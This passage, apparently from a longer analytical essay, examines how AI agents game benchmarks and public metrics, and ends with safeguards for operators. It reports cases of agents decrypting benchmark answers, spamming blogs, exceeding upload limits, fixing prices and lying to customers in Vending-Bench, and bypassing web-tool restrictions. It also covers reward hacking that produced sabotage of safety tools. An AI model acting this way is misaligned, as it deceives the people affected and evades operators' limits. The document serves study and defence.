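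BenchJack's patches would solve neither problem. A secure checker still rejects good work if its tests are wrong, and no checker can detect whether a model worked out an answer or reproduced it from training data. New tasks with better tests would help until those tasks appeared in training data too.

### Tests that reward broad ability

Even when tests are secure and no answers have leaked, developers have a reason to concentrate on the skills that a benchmark measures. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator wants models to be good at everything that matters to society but has tests for only some of it. The developer wants a high score and may know about important tasks the evaluator has never thought of.

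If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. The evaluator can instead draw a task at random and reveal it only after the developer has chosen a model. The developer then does best by preparing for every task it thinks might come up.

Suppose four skills matter equally, and performance in each is the square root of the hours spent on it. A developer has 100 hours, and the evaluator has tests for only two of the skills.

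| | Two tests published | Tests kept secret |
|---|---|---|
| Hours on each tested skill | 50 | 25 |
| Hours on each untested skill | 0 | 25 |
| Average score on the tested skills | 7.1 | 5.0 |
| Average performance on all four | 3.5 | 5.0 |

Keeping the test secret lowers the score by 29% and raises real performance by 41%. Secrecy works even though the evaluator has no test for two of the skills, because the developer believes they might be tested. Truong and colleagues prove that the loss to society is at most 4B × TV, where B is the largest difference in score between any two models on any task. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the developer's beliefs about the test are from the tasks' real importance. It ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap.

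The bluff becomes less effective with repetition. A score based on one random task is very noisy, so an evaluator will want to use more, but the developer learns something about what the evaluator tests from each task revealed. In the researchers' model, with F possible tasks and k revealed in each round, the loss after t rounds is at most 4B × kt ÷ (kt + F). With 400 possible tasks, this limit reaches half its maximum after 100 rounds of four tasks or 20 rounds of 20.

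Replacing old questions with similar new ones doesn't solve this, because the developer is learning which skills the test covers as well as the questions themselves. The evaluator has to find what the test omits, for example from users' complaints, and add it. Truong and colleagues simulated this with data from 48 AI test takers on a question set called MMLU-Pro. The loss kept growing over 200 rounds if the evaluator never filled the gaps. When the evaluator did fill them, the loss rose at first and then fell, and it fell further when the evaluator filled them faster.

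Existing benchmarks use parts of this approach. LiveBench updates its tasks every month using recent information, which protects against memorised answers, but it adds new skills only if its maintainers look for them. HELM, a broad collection of benchmarks from Stanford, publishes a fixed set of tasks. It added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds a year, so adopting new tests is a bigger obstacle than finding them.

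In the game, developers can raise a score only by improving at the tasks. It therefore leaves out agents that tamper with the checker, which secret tests don't prevent. Secret tests also require outsiders to trust the evaluator, because they can't easily inspect the questions for mistakes like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. An evaluator could publish questions once it stops using them, which would let outsiders check its work but also show developers what it had been testing.

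## What capable agents do when told to raise a public number

The case for expecting AI agents to game public metrics has four steps:

1. Many public metrics are cheap to raise without raising what they stand for.
2. A capable agent told to raise one will find the cheap ways.
3. It will use them unless something stops it.
4. Many agents will do this at the same time.

The earlier cases strongly support the first step but provide little evidence about the other three, because in nearly all of them a person decided to cheat. Michael Smith's scripts played the songs he told them to play. An agent given only a goal must find a method itself and choose to use it, and a model that can work out how to fake a listener may still refuse to do it.

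### Finding the cheap way

Benchmarks provide the most direct evidence for the second step. BenchJack found exploits because its makers told it to look for them, but Claude Opus 4.6 decrypted the answers to BrowseComp without being told to.

Researchers had already met this problem when training language models. Developers who train a model on human preferences can't ask people to judge every answer, so they use the score from a reward model, a second model that predicts people's judgements, as a proxy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when training optimizes heavily for that proxy. They used one large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and then selected answers by the smaller models' scores. Those scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell.

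When a program generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy likes best, the true score roughly follows

true gain = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the model would normally write, and α and β depend on the reward model. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2:

| Answers to choose from | d | True gain |
|---|---|---|
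| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 100,000 | 3.24 | 1.14 |
| 1 billion | 4.44 | 0.50 |

Choosing from ten answers brings most of the benefit, and much damage occurs only when choosing from an enormous number. Training a model directly on the proxy can change its behavior much more than picking the best of a few hundred answers. Gao and colleagues also found that larger reward models with more data held up better, so a better proxy delays the decline.

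A later result suggests that learning to cheat can change how a model behaves elsewhere. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of a model trained on real coding tasks from Claude's development. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model began hiding its intentions, cooperating with malicious actors and sabotaging safety tools, though nobody had trained or told it to. The researchers had given the model information about ways to cheat on such tasks, so the study is better evidence of the effects of cheating than of how readily a model discovers it.

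### Training on an audience's approval

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training a model to win over an audience makes it less honest. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for Amazon products, statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles.

1. The model writes two messages about the same product, candidate or article.
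2. Twenty simulated people, each with a biography and all played by GPT-4o-mini, comment on the messages and choose one.
3. The model trains on the message that most of them chose. In a second method, called text feedback, it also learns to predict their comments.
4. After training on 1,024 items, it competes with its original version on 1,024 new ones.

GPT-4o then checked the messages for false claims and other harms. El and Zou report that these harms rose even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

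The most striking result is a 7.5% gain in engagement alongside 188.6% more disinformation. The engagement figure is based on contests won, not likes or replies. The trained Qwen model won 57.5% of its contests with the original, 7.5 points better than an even split. Disinformation rose from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49.

For the other two tasks, the paper's summary pairs gains and harms that don't belong together. It sets a 6.3% gain in sales beside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods. The election gain is Llama's and the election harms are Qwen's. Matching each gain to the harm from the same model, trained with text feedback, gives a less dramatic picture:

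| Task and model | Contests won against the original | Harm | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | False product claims | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The sales result is negligible. GPT-4o checked the messages three times, and two of the checks gave 2.54% both before and after training. In the last row, the model became more popular and more accurate.

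Some of the disinformation was also minor. An article about a bombing in Quetta reported at least 78 deaths, and a trained model wrote 80. Readers shouldn't have to accept that error, but it is much less serious than inventing an atrocity.

The simulated audience is the main weakness. The characters played by GPT-4o-mini saw only the two messages, whereas real people can know or look up the facts and punish a false claim, as El and Zou acknowledge. They also tested the trained Llama model's product descriptions on real people, who preferred them to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This is good evidence that the appeal carries over to people, but it doesn't show whether the false claims contributed to it.

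El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, described by age, income and similar traits instead of biographies. The gains were about as large or larger, but the harms were less consistent. On average, populist language rose by 19% and false product claims by 18%, while election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell by 6%. Disinformation in the Qwen model's social media posts still rose by 77% when it trained on text feedback.

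Some evidence links winning approval to lying, but it is uneven. An operator who keeps whichever posts get the most views, as the people running Facebook's image pages did, also selects for approval. A model then trained on those posts can learn to exaggerate without being asked to.

### Agents with real audiences

AI Village, run by the research group AI Digest, gives agents from several companies their own computers, email and a group chat, then sets them a goal. Kozobarich reports in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that it began with four agents running two hours a day and has grown to 27 running eight hours a day. AI models write the summaries of what happened, and these may contain mistakes.

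In November 2025 the agents' goal was to start blogs and "establish an audience". Claude Haiku 4.5 led a campaign of comments on other people's data blogs, all telling the same story about a dashboard that showed one visitor when there had been 121. AI Digest's *Start a Substack and join the blogosphere* (2025) counts 50 successfully posted comments. The instructions had encouraged agents to respond to other bloggers, so commenting was fine, but vetting sites in bulk to leave the same anecdote on each was closer to advertising.

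Agents behaved similarly when given other goals. AI Digest reports that in a 2025 contest to run the most profitable merchandise shop, Claude Opus 4 won with $126 after flooding a publishing site with promotional articles. Agents told to make a puzzle game popular sent more than 120 marketing emails, though they spent most of their time fixing bugs.

A trial in May 2026 is the most revealing because it told agents to put quality before quantity. They were to run YouTube channels and publish between one and ten videos each. Several published ten on the first day, and one announced "MAXIMUM GOAL ACHIEVED". The organiser told them that this was the opposite of the goal and limited uploads to one a day. AI Digest's *Run your own Youtube channel!* (2026) describes much better work after that, with agents reviewing each other's videos scene by scene, but it also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had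 published about forty videos by the fifth day and Gemini 3.5 Flash ten in two days. If those counts are right, agents exceeded the new limit.

These agents turned a permitted maximum into a target. The organisers had not asked for views, so the agents weren't gaming a public number, but their behaviour is arguably more worrying because the number had no reward attached.

In these summaries, agents overdo something legitimate until it becomes spam. The summaries don't describe agents buying followers or inventing customers, but it's hard to know how much of that was restraint, because logins, paywalls and CAPTCHAs blocked many of the agents' more ordinary plans too. In a campaign against poverty, for example, the agents turned to emailing charities after failing to post on Reddit.

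Pressure in the instructions may make the spam worse. The mathematician Hannah Fry and her team asked an OpenClaw agent to sell novelty mugs, then told it they would switch it off if it made no sale by morning. Claw Times reports that it flooded inboxes and social media with promotions. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Gets Credit Card Access, Immediately Leaks Passwords, Fails Spectacularly* reports that it sold nothing. This was one agent on one night, with no calmer instruction for comparison.

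An agent called Kai Gritun had more success on GitHub. It opened an account on February 1, 2026 and within two weeks had proposed 103 code changes to 95 projects. Several important projects accepted some of them, and the agent cited the accepted changes when it emailed maintainers to ask for paid work, according to TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection*. Unlike a bought star, an accepted change means a maintainer looked at the code and wanted it. Maintainers also had to read the changes they didn't accept.

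Other agents with commercial targets have behaved better. Anthropic had Claude run a small shop and, in a prompt it has published, told Claude to generate profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Anthropic reports that in a second phase, with newer models, new tools and revised instructions, the shop did better and Claude became much better at dealing in good faith. Anthropic's partner, Andon Labs, has since put agents in charge of shops and cafés. One of these agents advertised for a barista, interviewed candidates by phone and made job offers (Fortune, 2026).

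Andon Labs also gave four agents a radio station each, $20 and an instruction to "turn a profit", according to Radio Online's *AI Run Radio Experiment Reveals Distinct Personalities*. Shimabukuro (2026) writes that the agents posted on social media and watched their audience figures. They therefore had a public number to try to raise. Both accounts cover the stations' personalities more than their marketing, so they are weak evidence that nobody inflated the audience figures.

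### Profit in simulated shops

The clearest examples of agents cheating without being told to come from Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulated vending-machine business. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model manages stock, prices and suppliers for a simulated year and is scored on its average bank balance over five runs. Although the balance is not a public metric, it creates a similar incentive because only the number counts.

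Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Andon Labs' account in Inc., it also fixed prices, lied to suppliers about exclusivity and lied to customers about refunds. The prompt did a good deal to encourage this, since AIport quotes it as telling the model to "do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance". A person given that instruction in a game might well bluff too, and a model that recognises a simulation may treat lying as one of the moves.

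But later models with the same objective behaved differently. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 formed fewer price cartels than its predecessors and that the researchers found no deception. It also earned less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published the next month, describes Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards the earlier models and reports that it rationalised its misconduct. The instruction alone therefore doesn't determine whether an agent cheats. Training also has a large effect, which can reverse from one model to the next.

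Claude Opus 5 then set a record of $11,182 in a competition against other models. It invented supplier bids, broke agreements with its rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. In the same competition, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it (Vending Times, *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*, 2026).

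The best-behaved Claude model did worse than the record-holder, Opus 5, which cheated. But these are different models, and Opus 5 may have won through better management, so the results don't show that honesty costs money. An unsigned summary by Distill Intelligence says that GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in the competitive version without deceiving anyone. To measure how much cheating helps, Andon Labs would have to run the same model with and without the opportunity to cheat.

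### Working around restrictions

An agent could also meet a rule that blocks the cheap way, such as a limit on posts. In October 2026 Anthropic reported how Claude had sometimes behaved when it met obstacles on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action:

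- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form that it should not have submitted
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using URL shorteners to avoid the limits of its own web-reading tool

None of this concerned a public metric, and Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world impact. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations.

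The case of the URL shorteners is the closest parallel to leaderboard gaming. The tool limited which addresses it would open, much as a site limits how many posts an account may publish, and Claude looked for a form of request that the limit didn't cover. A list of incidents can't show how often this happens, because it leaves out the times Claude met a restriction and stopped. It does show that Claude can resort to a workaround during an ordinary task, with no ranking or prize.

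### What might stop them

The third step includes the condition "unless something stops it". The serious candidates for stopping it are the model's own training, other AI systems that catch the cheating, and the law.

Training has worked at least once, with Opus 4.8. In a private test of posts for Moltbook, agents also ignored crude instructions and skipped posts that pushed too hard for engagement. But a model refuses only if it recognises that something is wrong, which is easier with a request for 500 invented hotel reviews than with a fifty-first blog comment that looks just like the first. Developers can also block harmful training jobs. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI blocked the job because it involved elections. They note that no comparable block applied to sales or social media.

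AI detects problems best when a program can test for them, as with the benchmark flaws that BenchJack found. El and Zou's GPT-4o checker agreed with human labels about 90% of the time on most harms, so an operator could run a similar checker on every post before publication. Their checker did worse on encouragement of harmful behaviour, missing 4 of the 10 examples people had marked.

Legal liability gives operators a reason to care about what their agents do. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about 800 Canadian dollars to a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The same principle extends easily to an agent that posts false reviews.

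Criminal law is harder to apply, because fraud requires intent. Smith's emails showed that he knew what he was doing. An operator who types "get us to 10,000 followers" and never reads the logs may not know how the agent did it. But if the operator keeps the agent's log, it could be a more complete record of the scheme than Smith's emails were. Requiring operators to keep such logs would therefore help enforcement more than raising the maximum fine, which does little to deter a seller whom the regulator can't identify or reach.

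### Many agents at once

A small share of cheaters can take most of the top places on a leaderboard. In the earlier worked example, 20 gamers among 1,000 entrants took eight or nine of the top ten. If 10,000 businesses give an agent the same goal and it fakes signals for 2% of them, people looking at the top of the chart will see those 200 campaigns much more often than the other 9,800.

Agents also differ from human gamers in being copies. Ten thousand app developers with different scruples may all use agents that run on the same model. If the model's developer replaces it with one that cheats more readily, the conduct of every business that uses it can change within days. A single correction by the model's developer also reaches all of them, which no regulator of human sellers can achieve.

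There is little direct evidence of agents swarming a metric on their own. Moltbook had many agents, but *When Agents Talk* points out that people wrote the files that set their beliefs, personalities and posting rules. In the AI Village trial, several agents made the same mistake on the same day, but they shared a chat room and congratulated each other on their video counts.

### Institutions that steer by numbers

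Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, extended this worry from charts to society in his essay "What failure looks like" (2019). He observed that it's easier to pursue goals we can measure than goals we can't. Reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime, and raising reported life satisfaction is easier than helping people live well. Machine learning widens this gap because it can search through a huge range of strategies for ones that improve the metric.

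In Christiano's account, companies, governments and investors come to rely on AI systems that pursue such measures. For a while things really do improve. Eventually the systems raise the numbers mostly by manipulating the people and records behind them, and attempts at reform fail because the same systems shape what reformers see. Society loses its ability to steer gradually, without any one disaster. (The essay's second part concerns AI systems that seek influence for themselves, which is a separate danger.)

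The economist Robin Hanson replied the same year that this is a version of the principal–agent problem, in which someone hires another person whose work they can't fully observe. He argued that economists have studied that problem for decades and have not found that it generally gets worse when the agent is smarter. In a 2020 review of that research, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson concluded that it neither confirms nor refutes Christiano's story. The models in that research seldom include an agent far more capable than its employer, and they usually assume that contracts remain enforceable.

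Hanson's objection is sound but incomplete. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the drift towards measured tasks doesn't depend on how clever the worker is. But greater capability makes gaming easier, and in Hennessy and Goodhart's model, easier gaming means more of it. Capability also makes checking easier, so the outcome depends on which gets easier faster. For reviews that require a purchase, neither has become much easier. Reports of software flaws became easy to write well before they became easy to check, which left curl's volunteers with the extra work.

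The cases of gaming support the beginning of Christiano's story but fit its end poorly. Measured goals do displace unmeasured ones, and some decisions already pass from one automated system to another based on a false number, as when an OpenClaw agent chose Silverfort's skill because of its score. But people noticed all of these problems and acted, sometimes years late. X shut off Kaito's data, curl stopped paying, and a court sent Smith to prison. The warning signs for the later steps of the story are cases where a platform judges its own success by a number it also defines, such as Meta's figure for views of "original" videos.

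### Rules for deploying an agent

An operator who wants an agent to raise a public number honestly can do several things about it now.

The first is to limit accounts and volume in the software instead of in the prompt. AI Village's agents treated a written maximum of ten videos as a goal, and some apparently ignored the stricter limit that followed. If the publishing tool accepts only one post a day from one account, the agent has no limit to interpret. The operator should also give the agent no way to open new accounts, since Claude got around the limits of its web-reading tool. A sensible limit is the number of posts someone at the company will read.

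An agent's accounts should disclose that an AI runs them and name the person or company responsible. Fry's agent signed her name to a letter without permission, and anyone who received it would have blamed her. Readers give lower scores to reviews with an AI label, so some operators who compete for attention won't disclose voluntarily, and platforms would have to require it of everyone.

The operator also needs a second measure that the agent can't see and doesn't train on. Truong and colleagues' model shows why secrecy helps, and El and Zou's results give an idea of how much checking is needed. Suppose the share of an agent's posts that contain false claims rises from 1.66% to 4.79% as it learns what gets attention. A reviewer checks 200 random posts against their sources and raises an alarm if seven or more are false. This catches the rise about 85% of the time, and gives a false alarm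 about 5% of the time when the rate hasn't risen. In a sample of 20, the reviewer would expect less than one false post even after the rise.

Where possible, the target should be a verified outcome, such as sales that customers keep or forecasts that come true. Vending-Bench shows that this isn't enough. The money in Opus 5's account was real within the simulation, but Opus 5 owed some of it to customers. A profit target should therefore subtract unpaid refunds and count complaints, including those the agent has closed. Even then, it leaves out the burden on strangers. Claude Opus 4 made a real profit of $126, but that figure doesn't account for the people who had to scroll past its articles.

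The agent should stop when the public number rises and the hidden measure gets worse, and a person should review its work before it starts again. In Gao and colleagues' curves, once the real result has peaked, each further gain in the proxy makes it worse. The check has to be frequent. In July 2026 Claude sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", The Business Times reported in October.

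A stopping rule works only if the agent can accept failure, which is hard for an agent that has been told to "do whatever it takes" or threatened with being switched off by morning. During the YouTube trial, GPT-5.5 couldn't check the sound on its videos, so it published nothing all week and missed the minimum of one video. An operator should want an agent that can miss a target for that reason.
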